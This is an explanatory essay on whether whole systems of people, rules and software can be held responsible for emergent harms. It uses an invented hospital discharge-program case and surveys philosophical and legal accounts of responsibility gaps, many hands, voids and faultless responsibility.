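# Holding a Whole System of People and Machines Responsible for Emergent Harms

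## What it means to hold a whole system responsible

In both morality and law, responsibility for a harm usually falls on a person who did wrong. This works less well for hospitals, airlines, banks and ministries, which combine staff, written rules, outside suppliers and computer programs. The combination sometimes injures people even though no participant intended the injury or had control over it. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who should answer for such harms. One proposal is that the whole system, including its people, is responsible.

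### An invented case: the hospital

In this invented case, a hospital short of beds buys a bed-allocation program from an outside company. Each morning the program scores every patient by how safely they could go home and marks those above a cut-off as ready for discharge. The cut-off drops when many people are waiting for a bed, a feature the company's manual describes. A three-member committee (a physician, a finance officer and the head of information systems) tried the program for one quiet summer month, found no problems and approved it. Ward staff follow the program's advice unless they see a clear reason not to, as the hospital's guideline requires.

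In January the wards fill up, the cut-off drops, and nurses have less time to look for reasons not to follow the advice. That month the hospital sends 40 patients home too early. Nobody breaks a rule, since the company meets its contract, the committee follows its procedure and the staff follow the guideline.

The hospital, the company, the guideline and the program form a socio-technical system, a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce outcomes none of them produces alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) states that the human and technical components of such systems affect each other. The crowding in January changed both the advice and how closely the staff looked at it.

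The early discharges are an emergent harm, one that results from the interaction of a system's parts and that no investigator can trace to one faulty part or one person's plan. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation over outcomes, describes a closely related kind, collective harm, which several people's acts or omissions explain together but no single contribution explains alone. In its example, a fallen beam has pinned a man down after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his cries and walk on. It would have taken two of them to lift the beam and save him. Each passer-by plainly did wrong, which makes the case easier than the hospital's, where it is unclear that anyone did.

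An agent is anything that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them. Each nurse and each committee member is an agent. Programs can be agents to different degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties that make a program more of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as if built for a measurable objective, and its decisions depend on one another over a long period. The bed program has an objective, but nurses carry out every discharge, so it is not much of an agent. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a program an agent does not shift any moral responsibility from people to the program. Moral agency also requires the ability to grasp reasons for and against one's acts and to act on those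 reasons. Whether a hospital can be an agent distinct from its members depends on the further conditions for group agency.

A legal person is an entity that the law allows to own property, owe duties, sue and be sued. The hospital and the company are legal persons, so a court can order the hospital to pay even while philosophers disagree about whether the hospital did anything. The committee ordinarily is not a legal person, because it is only a part of the hospital. The program is not one either, since no legal system gives AI systems this status, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

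### Five things called responsibility

"The hospital is responsible for the early discharges" can mean at least five things, and people who disagree about the sentence often interpret it differently. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated several senses of "responsibility" in 1968, and many later lists draw on his. Porter and colleagues distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame, two duties to explain oneself, and a duty to promote good outcomes. Together, these lists give five senses that matter for emergent harms.

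The weakest kind of responsibility is causing the harm. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), under which something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to bring about the outcome and would not have been enough without it. At the hospital, one such set contains the company's cut-off rule, the committee's approval, the staff's habit of following the advice, and the January crowding. If any one were missing, the others would not have produced 40 early discharges. The company, the committee and the staff therefore all count as causes, and so does the crowding, though it is not a person. The test also handles duplicate causes. If two doctors signed a discharge form that needed only one signature, neither signature made a difference given the other, but each is a cause because it completes a sufficient set that leaves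 the other out. So many things are causes in this sense that identifying them does little, on its own, to settle who is responsible in a stronger sense.

Being to blame is a much harder standard to meet, because it means being at fault for a wrong one could have avoided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share at least three conditions: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, could know and consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. A nurse who discharged one patient in January could not see the other 39, and she had little reason to distrust advice that had worked in the trial. The committee is more open to blame, since a careful committee would perhaps have asked for a winter trial. Nobody broke a rule, but that does not clear its members, because people can be careless within the rules. If any reasonable committee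 would have done the same, though, there may be no individual to blame.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. The hospital is the most likely to be liable here, because it is a legal person, employs the staff and probably has insurance. Such practical reasons are common. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that the accountable party need not be the one directly responsible for the harm, and may be chosen for its wealth, its ability to explain or its high position in the organisation.

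Cooper and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable, in his view, when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which may ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. The forum might be the 40 patients, a health inspectorate or a journalist. The hospital's director plausibly owes them an explanation even if she took up her post in February, but she may be unable to give one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she has made because it rests on an opaque program. They also describe public bodies that have gradually lost discretion to private IT specialists, whom the public can hardly scrutinise. At the hospital, the company's engineers may be the only people who know why a given patient's score rose, and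 they may have no duty to tell the patient.

The duty to prevent a repeat is forward-looking. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) proposes that, after an organisational failure, particular overseers be named and made responsible for monitoring the organisation's structure and changing it where necessary. The hospital's overseer could be a newcomer who had no part in the January discharges. Thompson still sees a need to look for individual errors. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately declined to assign individual blame, and in his view its report therefore left reformers unsure which offices to redesign. A person must also be able to carry out the duty. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other tasks. An order for every nurse to recheck every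 recommendation while also clearing beds by noon probably fails to meet the last two requirements.

So for the same month of discharges, the company, the committee and the staff can all be causes while nobody is to blame. The hospital can still be liable, the director can owe an explanation, and a new officer can have the duty to prevent a repeat. Calling "the system" responsible therefore means almost nothing until the speaker specifies which sense of responsibility they mean.

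### Many hands

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to find who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them.

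A good investigation can reduce the part of the difficulty that comes from missing information, but some difficulty remains even when all the facts are known. In the 2014 article, Thompson notes that even after an investigator has assigned everyone as much blame as possible, the harm can still exceed the sum of what the individuals did. One committee's failure to ask about winter and some hurried mornings on the wards do not seem to add up to a wrong as serious as endangering 40 patients.

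Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay that Cooper and colleagues revisit. She found many hands at four levels. No single person in a software company is responsible for all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. Finished programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware also affects how the whole system behaves, so a fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them. Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer instead of a person, and software firms keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

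The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, is the standard real example. Over two years it gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the eventual deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the factors in the accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed them, concluded that it is hard to blame a single person, because any one participant's failings might not have been fatal without the rest.

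Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors use a stricter definition. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they speak of many hands only where it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible. This is more precise, but it assumes that a collective can be morally responsible, which is the question at the hospital. Thompson's looser definition leaves that question open, so it is the safer starting point.

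### The responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap came from thinking about machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. An operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual has control, because the manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use. The operator can therefore predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, a man who burns down his house with a properly used candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

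A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because its operating rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent it. Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does.

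A gap of this kind can arise with only one operator and one learning machine. The hospital case as told involves only the problem of many hands, which doesn't require a learning machine. The manual described the falling cut-off, so on Matthias's scheme control had passed to the hospital as operator. If the program also kept adjusting its scores from the hospital's discharge records, the case would involve both problems.

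Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the original notion of a responsibility gap is too narrow, because bureaucracies and firms can produce gaps in blame without any learning machine, and because gaps can also arise in explanation and prevention. The term now commonly covers any case where blame or liability seems due but no person meets the conditions for it. Whether such gaps exist is disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, for example, argues that autonomous systems need not create them.

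### Three broad answers

On one view, only individuals are responsible. Thompson argued in 1980 that we distort the notion of responsibility if we make the person at the top answer for everything or spread responsibility over the collective, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and willed. An investigator at the hospital would keep looking at committee members, engineers and nurses, and would treat any part of the harm not covered by their faults as misfortune.

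Others hold that some organised wholes are responsible as well. Porter and colleagues describe the moral agency of institutions as the prevailing view in philosophy, though they treat it as ultimately reducible to the agency of the members. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) summarises a bolder view from Philip Pettit, that a collective agent can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, a "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. A merely random collection of people is not organised in this way. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, it has no cooperation or other relationship that creates an entity able to bear a responsibility of its own. The three passers-by in the earthquake are such a collection, but the hospital, with its committee and guidelines, may not be.

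One can also hold that someone should pay for or repair the harm even if nobody is to blame. Floridi (2016) would assign responsibility to every node in a network that causally contributed to the outcome, whatever its intentions. His model is strict liability, the legal rule that makes a party pay without proof of fault. The company, the committee and the staff would all carry some of the responsibility. Matthias mentions an older arrangement, in which society covers the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance.

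### The order of the questions

A judge, investigator or regulator reviewing the 40 discharges must settle several questions before choosing one of these answers, and most of those questions depend on an earlier one.

1. Can individuals answer for the harm? This comes first because, as Thompson warns, a finding against the organisation alone treats all its members as equally to blame or excuses them all.
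2. Where does the system begin and end? It might be the hospital, or the hospital together with the company and its program. Until she has drawn the line there is nothing definite to test.
3. Is whatever lies inside the line an agent, or only a set of parts that happen to interact?
4. If it is an agent, can it deserve blame? That requires a capacity to grasp reasons and act on them, which plenty of agents lack.
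5. What does the law make of it? She has to know whose acts and knowledge count as the hospital's, and who pays when the advice came from a machine. A negative answer on blame does not end the matter, because liability can exist without it.
6. What follows for the people inside? A fine on the hospital comes out of the budget that pays its nurses and treats its patients, including people who had no part in what happened in January.

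## Checking first whether individuals can answer for the harm

Blaming the hospital as a whole matters most when its members can't fully answer for the harm. If the three committee members had known that the program became unsafe in winter and had approved it anyway, an investigator could name the people at fault, and a finding against the hospital would add little. She needs to know what the members can answer for before she can judge how much is left for the hospital.

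Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, says a gap exists when the leading theories let us assign less responsibility than strong intuitions call for. A gap can therefore remain even when several people are partly to blame. In an example he takes from Pettit, a ferry sank in the English Channel on March 6, 1987, and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts identified nobody whose own fault seemed serious enough to match the deaths.

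A storm that destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions leaves no gap in responsibility, because nobody thinks anyone should be blamed, even though the owner may want someone to blame. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose conditions for a gap Da Silva reports, asks whether a person who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. A doctor who relaxed her standards whenever beds ran short, and so sent 40 patients home too early, would certainly be blamed. Himmelreich also requires that the harm was done by at least a minimal agent, which rules out storms. Whether the hospital or its program meets that requirement is a separate question, but the comparison with the doctor gives the investigator a reason to keep looking.

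### Contribution, knowledge and control

Blame normally requires contribution, knowledge and control, and in an emergent harm each condition tends to fail for a different group of people.

The contribution condition seldom fails outright, since the company, the committee and the staff all pass the NESS test. But many of their contributions look tiny. One nurse sent home one of the 40 patients, and the outcome would have been the same if one committee member had voted the other way.

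The knowledge condition is not met because the people involved each knew only part of what mattered. The company's engineers knew that the cut-off dropped when many people were waiting, but not how little time nurses have in January. The nurses knew how rushed they were, but probably few of them had opened the manual. The committee had seen one quiet month. Anyone who had all this information could have predicted the danger, but perhaps nobody had it all. The committee has the weakest excuse, because it could have read the manual and asked the wards about winter.

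As for control, a nurse could keep a particular patient in bed, but she couldn't add beds or raise the cut-off. People could still easily blame her, since they often blame the operator nearest to the harm. The company could raise the cut-off but couldn't see the wards. The committee could have refused the program or demanded a winter trial, so it had the most control over whether the hospital relied on the advice.

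### Putting a number on a contribution

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure how much one person's act mattered. An act is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. If an act was not decisive, they count the fewest other things that would have had to change to make it so. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

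Suppose the hospital committee decides by majority and approves the program 3–0. If only the physician had voted no, the program would still have passed 2–1. Her vote would have been decisive if one colleague had voted no, so k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the other two members. If the vote is 2–1 in favor, each yes vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each member who voted yes has a degree of 1, while the dissenter has a degree of 0.

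In Chockler and Halpern's examples of larger elections, a voter on the winning side of an 11–0 vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others must switch before her vote can decide the result. A voter in a 1001–0 election has a degree of 1/501, and each winning voter in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1. The method also works for omissions. Each of the three passers-by who left the man under the beam has a degree of 1/2, because one other person would have had to stop before her help could have saved him.

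A member's degree of responsibility depends on the voting rule as well as the count. If the hospital had required unanimity, any member could have blocked the program alone, so a 3–0 approval would give all three a degree of 1. The degree also depends on how much voting power each person has. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter who casts a block of eight votes has a degree of 1. A second voter on the same side has a degree of 1/2, because her vote becomes decisive only if the first voter splits the block four to four.

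These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. Three committee members at 1/2 add up to 1.5, and two at 1 add up to 2, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure nevertheless roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But a member who wins a 2–1 vote and then persuades the dissenter halves her own score, though persuading a colleague hardly makes her less responsible.

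The result also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. Suppose that 40 nurses each discharged one patient early. Each nurse has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the harm to her own patient. If the harm is instead "at least 20 early discharges in January", her degree falls to 1/21, because 20 other nurses would have had to act differently before her own decision made a difference. An investigator who looks only at the monthly total may therefore conclude that the nurses hardly mattered, while one who looks only at single patients may conclude that they mattered most.

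The degree of responsibility does not depend on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second number, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed before acting. They imagine a prisoner killed by a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

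Suppose a member at the hospital thought there was a one in ten chance that the program would fail in winter and expected both colleagues to approve. Her degree of blame is 1/10 × 1/2, or 1/20. If a careful reading of the manual would have raised the chance to six in ten, her degree of blame based on what she should have believed is 3/10. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on the doctor's actual beliefs, her degree of blame is 0, but a lawyer can argue that she should have checked the literature, which documents the danger. The formula does not settle which beliefs to use, and when someone may have been careless, most of the argument will be about that.

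Both numbers also leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. They say that Truman was plainly partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly requires considering what else he could have done. A committee member who approved the program to save money would score the same as one who approved it because patients were waiting on trolleys.

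### Responsibility voids

Whether anyone is morally responsible is a different question from how much each act mattered. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees call an outcome a "responsibility void" when it results from several people's actions but none of them is responsible for it. They set three conditions for responsibility: the person must be capable of planning and of telling right from wrong, her conduct must have been a cause on the NESS test, and she must have had a reasonable alternative with a lower chance of contributing to the outcome. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life fails the last condition.

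Voids can arise in simple situations. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they will meet at Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each picks one without knowing what the other will do, and they miss each other. Neither could have made a meeting more likely by picking the other place, so neither is responsible for the failure.

Pettit found a supposed void in committee voting. A three-member workplace committee must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures, and the cut goes through only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to a different question, so each opposes the cut, but every question passes 2–1 and the cut takes effect. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have blocked it by voting no on a second question against her real opinion. The void appears only if such tactical voting is morally impermissible, so they call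 it a normative void. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone justifiably but falsely rules out the bad outcome. They consider both kinds unlikely in committees but are less sure about other settings.

By their conditions, the hospital's approval was probably not a void. Each member could have voted no, which would have kept her out of the majority that approved the program. There would be an epistemic void only if all three were justified in giving no weight to the possibility of a bad winter. That is hard to believe after one summer month and with a manual that described the falling cut-off.

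Braham and van Hees also prove that avoiding voids has a price. No decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes can meet all of these conditions:

- No single person can force whichever outcome she likes.
- Every feature of every outcome has someone responsible for it.
- Everyone who is responsible for part of an outcome is responsible for the same features of it.

They illustrate the last condition with a department choosing between two theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The votes tie, and the chairman's vote for Ben decides it. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a theorist but not for hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man but not for hiring a theorist. Braham and van Hees would rather accept this fragmentation than voids, which would let culpable managers escape responsibility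 after a serious corporate harm. The theorem shows that some possible course of events contains a void or fragmentation, but not that such events are likely.

Fragmentation describes the hospital fairly well. The engineers may answer for a cut-off that dropped under pressure, the committee for relying on a summer trial, and some staff for checking too little. But all of these together endangered the patients, and it is hard to say how responsible each person is for that.

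### The three factories

A stricter test of control produces many more voids. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible for a harm only if, at some point leading up to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In their example, three factories must each dump one load of pollutant into one of three lakes. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. Two loads in one lake kill its fish. Harm means dead fish in any lake, so a factory cannot clear itself by sparing one lake and endangering another.

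If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive. Whatever the first factory does, for example, the other two may both choose lake C. So nobody is responsible under this test, no matter how many fish die.

Suppose instead that the factories choose in turn. If the first picks lake A and the second picks B, the third can save all the fish by picking C, and is responsible if it doesn't. But if the first picks A and the second picks C, the third has to put a second load in one of those lakes. The second could have picked B, but the outcome would then have depended on the third, so the second had no way to guarantee that all the fish would survive, and nobody is responsible.

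Mohsen and Naumov then put two factories under one company. The table lists the six sequences that kill fish, with the party responsible for each.

| Lakes chosen by factories 1, 2, 3 | Three separate owners | Amber owns 1 and 2, Green owns 3 | Pink owns 1, Purple owns 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | Factory 3 | Green | Purple |
| A, C, A | Nobody | Nobody | Purple |
| A, C, C | Nobody | Nobody | Purple |
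| B, B, A | Nobody | Nobody | Purple |
| B, B, C | Nobody | Nobody | Purple |
| B, C, C | Factory 3 | Green | Purple |

Purple closes the gap because it moves after Pink and makes every later choice. If Pink uses lake A, Purple can send its loads to B and C, and if Pink uses B, Purple can send them to C and A. Amber also controls two factories, but it chooses first, so Green may still ruin the result whatever Amber does. Joining the first and third factories would fail too, since the second factory's choice would come between theirs. Joining factories under one party therefore closes the gap only if that party can secure a safe result whatever the others do.

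Troublingly, Amber is not responsible under this test even when it makes sure that fish die by sending both its loads to lake B, because it could never have made sure that they lived. Mohsen and Naumov recognise that one might blame a party for making harm unavoidable, but treat this as a different form of responsibility. An investigator would surely want to count it. The avoidance condition of Braham and van Hees is also easier to meet, because it requires only a lower chance of contributing, not a guarantee. If the first factory had good reason to expect the third to use lake A, it could have lowered its risk by using B. The number of gaps therefore depends a good deal on how much control a theory requires.

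At the hospital, a nurse could always have prevented any single early discharge by keeping the patient in. But if the harm includes what happens to people who then wait too long for a bed, she had no safe choice, much like the third factory when the first two have used A and C. A manager in charge of both discharges and planned admissions might have had a safe choice, because he could have postponed operations until the crowding eased. If one person runs discharges and another runs admissions, each can truthfully say that the result depended on the other.

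Mohsen and Naumov consider one responsible party the minimum for closing the gap, but they would like several parties to be responsible for each harm so that they can check one another. In a second example, six factories choose in turn, each lake borders four of them, and it takes four loads to kill a lake's fish. Three AI agents each direct one of the first three factories and one of the last three. Fish can die only if two of the last three factories both add to a lake that already has two loads. Different agents control those two factories, and either could have refused, so both agents are responsible.

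### Whether the gaps are real

The dispute over gaps grew mostly out of cases involving learning machines. Besides the lift, Matthias discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care over false alarms, which can cause patients great financial and emotional trouble. The example partly weakens his argument, because people chose which errors to tolerate. The bed program is similar, because the company decided that the cut-off should fall when the hospital filled up.

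Robert Sparrow raised the problem for autonomous weapons in 2007. According to Da Silva, the worry is that neither soldiers nor developers can fully answer for such a weapon's decisions, and Sparrow called for a ban partly for that reason. Banning bed-allocation programs would remove one contributor from the hospital case, but crowded wards and a hurried committee using a paper checklist could still produce early discharges.

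John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some are welcome. Some decisions do harm whichever way they go. As Da Silva summarises the argument, handing such a decision to a machine can spare people the anguish of making it, which can be worthwhile even if nobody is then responsible for the harm. Choosing who leaves when every bed is full may be such a decision. But Danaher's argument covers only harm that no better choice would have avoided. If a winter trial would have exposed the problem, the 40 discharges were not tragic in his sense, and the hospital shouldn't be able to excuse them by pointing to the program.

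Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. On Da Silva's account, Tigard thinks that other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some cases where blame seems to have no target. Peter Königs calls gaps a "philosophical mirage", arguing that AI systems are not truly autonomous and that the harm they do comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. The investigator should therefore look hard for recklessness at the company and on the committee, but Königs's argument does not show that she will find enough. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap reduces either to the problem of many hands, which the hospital case already involves, or to the question of collective agency.

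Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and finds that too many people are responsible. He focuses on answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything that duty required. His example is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through pure bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

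Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach but fails to do so, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, a driver who has failed to keep a pedestrian safe has to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. Other theorists of answerability disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, says the driver is not answerable because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made.

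If an autonomous lorry hits someone, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all meet Kiener's conditions. At the hospital, the company's engineers, the committee members and the nurses would meet them too, since they all had some duty to guard against unsafe discharges. A patient could ask any of them for an explanation. But each might truthfully reply that she took reasonable care, which would leave the patient with nobody to blame. Kiener has shown at most that there is no gap in answerability. Da Silva makes a similar point about theories that multiply the kinds of responsibility, which can fill a gap in one kind while leaving a gap in another.

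Blaming individuals at the hospital accounts for part of the harm. The committee had the manual, the power to refuse and a poor reason for confidence, so the investigator can fairly fault it for carelessness. That fault still looks small beside 40 endangered patients. Pettit and his co-author Christian List would blame the group for the rest, which requires the hospital to be something one can blame.

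### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, tries to deal with the remainder without looking for fault. He considers harms that arise from actions that are each morally neutral. He argues that an ethics built around intentions misses these harms because intentions do not add up the way causes do. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and together they cause a disaster, it does not follow that they meant to cause it.

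Floridi's procedure borrows from the training of neural networks, in which an error at the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. One identifies the harmful outcome and the network of agents that caused it, and holds every agent in the network fully responsible by default. The agents change their behaviour, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Agents are excused if they can show they had no part in the harm. Floridi states that responsibility does not pass from the agents to the network, so his proposal does not hold the hospital as a whole responsible.

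Two Dutch court cases show how the default can be overridden. Dutch traffic rules let at most two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third joins them, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth ship moored beside three others on a river where the law allowed only three abreast. The court held only the fourth responsible, since the other three would have found it much harder to move. Floridi suggests that many cases will fall between these two, with each agent responsible in proportion to its ability to avoid the outcome.

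The company and the committee are more like the cyclists. The company could have changed the cut-off and the committee could have suspended the program, each without waiting for the other. A nurse with a full ward resembles one of the three moored ships. She might have refused the advice for one patient, but refusing it all month would have put her in conflict with the hospital's guideline. Floridi concedes that resistance is harder for some people than for others, and that a successful executive can challenge a boss at less risk than a young employee can.

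He also expects the objection that full responsibility without fault is unfair. He replies that some responsibility is simply tragic, and that people who know beforehand that they will all answer for the outcome can restrain themselves and each other. He admits that this may make people too cautious, and proposes incentives for reasonable risks, much as insurance works in business. The second reply barely applies to the January discharges, because nobody had told the nurses or the committee that each would answer for all 40. The hospital could tell them before the next winter.

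## Deciding where the system begins and ends

If the committee's carelessness accounts for only part of the harm, the investigator may want to blame "the system" for the rest, but she must then say which system she means. Suppose she asks whether the system could have avoided the early discharges. A ward mostly could not, because it had no spare beds and had a guideline to follow. The hospital could have postponed operations, and the health service, if it sets the hospital's budget, could have paid for more beds. Her verdict on the same events in January therefore depends on which of these she counts as the system.

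### Five places to draw the line

| System | What lies inside | What went wrong, seen from there | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and nurse | One recommendation and one decision to follow it | A hurried check of bad advice | The committee, the company, the managers who set staffing |
| Ward | The staff, their habits and their workload | A crowded month under a guideline from above | The committee and the company |
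| Hospital | The wards, committee, guideline, admissions and installed program | Reliance in winter on a tool tried only in summer | The company and the health service |
| Hospital and supplier | All of the above, plus the engineers and the manual | Two organisations that never compared what they knew | The health service |
| Health service | Every hospital, budget and supply contract | Too few beds for an ordinary winter | Hardly anyone |

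Leaving the company outside the system does not clear it, because the investigator can still judge it separately, but she may forget to. A wide boundary can also excuse people who are inside it. If she concludes that "the health service" sent 40 patients home too early, the committee's summer trial becomes a small detail in an account of national budgets.

The choice of boundary also changes what knowledge can be attributed to the system. Only a boundary that includes both the hospital and the company covers everything the nurses and the engineers knew between them. But if the two groups never spoke to each other, including both in the system does not mean that anyone knew of the danger.

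Porter and colleagues recognise three kinds of actor: AI systems, individual people and institutions. They leave open whether to add teams of people and AI systems, or groups within an institution. The hospital already counts as an institution, but the ward and the nurse with her program would each need a new category.

### People and machines as one actor

Some theorists think an investigator makes a mistake by separating the people from the machines. The sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop actor-network theory, which explains events through the links among people and things without assuming that only people act. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), he argues that the slogans "guns kill people" and "people kill people" both wrongly assume that the person and the gun stay the same when they come together. Someone who wanted only to injure an enemy may want to kill him after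 picking up a gun. For Latour, the actor is then the person and the gun combined, and everything that took part, human or not, shares responsibility for the action. He likewise says that "the U.S. Air Force flies", rather than its B-52s, because flying takes airports and pilots as well as planes.

In their introduction to another chapter by Latour, the editors stress that the theory does not credit machines with human thought or decisions. Machines constrain people through their design. For example, a driver cannot get 100 miles per gallon from an engine that isn't built for it.

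This describes the wards rather well. Without the program, a nurse would ask which patients are well enough to leave. With it, she asks whether there is a clear reason to keep a patient whom the program has marked as ready, which is an easier question to hurry through. But Latour's theory gives the investigator no place to stop. He points out that people treat an overhead projector as one thing until it breaks, when repairers open it and find many parts, each of which may have parts of its own. The bed program looked like a single item on the ward until January, but an investigator who examines it will find a cut-off rule, a manual, a contract and a committee. Saying that all of these share responsibility for an action also seems to mean little more than that they all helped to cause it.

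In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) makes a claim about moral responsibility as well as agency. The title refers to the assumption that an agent ends at its skin. Hanson argues that if an action needs several people and things, the agent that performs it consists of all of them. He calls this an extended agency. His opening example is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients for donated organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance and the balance among member countries.

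Hanson illustrates the moral claim with a murder. One conspirator provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that only the conspirators could foresee the death and choose otherwise, and he does not hold the car responsible by itself. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for running someone down unless it happens, and that it took the conspirators and the car together to do it. He concludes that the whole they formed is responsible.

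But the murder also required the victim to run into the street, and nobody would make him part of the agent responsible for his own death. Being necessary for a wrong is different from being answerable for it. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, had already objected that an object in such a system does not become morally responsible just because it is causally necessary. He was replying to Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, which treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. On that premise the system's boundary has to be very wide, since everything that passes the NESS test is a candidate for inclusion.

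Hanson does see the need for a limit, and would disregard parts that made little difference, such as the make of the car, and parts that are always there, such as gravity. The crowding in January made a large difference and was not always there, so by this rule it is part of the responsible agency, and presumably so are the patients who were waiting for beds.

Hanson has two better arguments. One concerns a woman who rides a bicycle, later drives a car, and then becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously although she is the same careful person throughout, and Hanson explains this by saying that woman-and-bicycle and woman-and-missiles are different agents. A simpler explanation is that one person can have heavier duties when she controls more dangerous things, just as a committee that approves a program for a whole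 hospital has to take more care than a nurse trying it on one patient.

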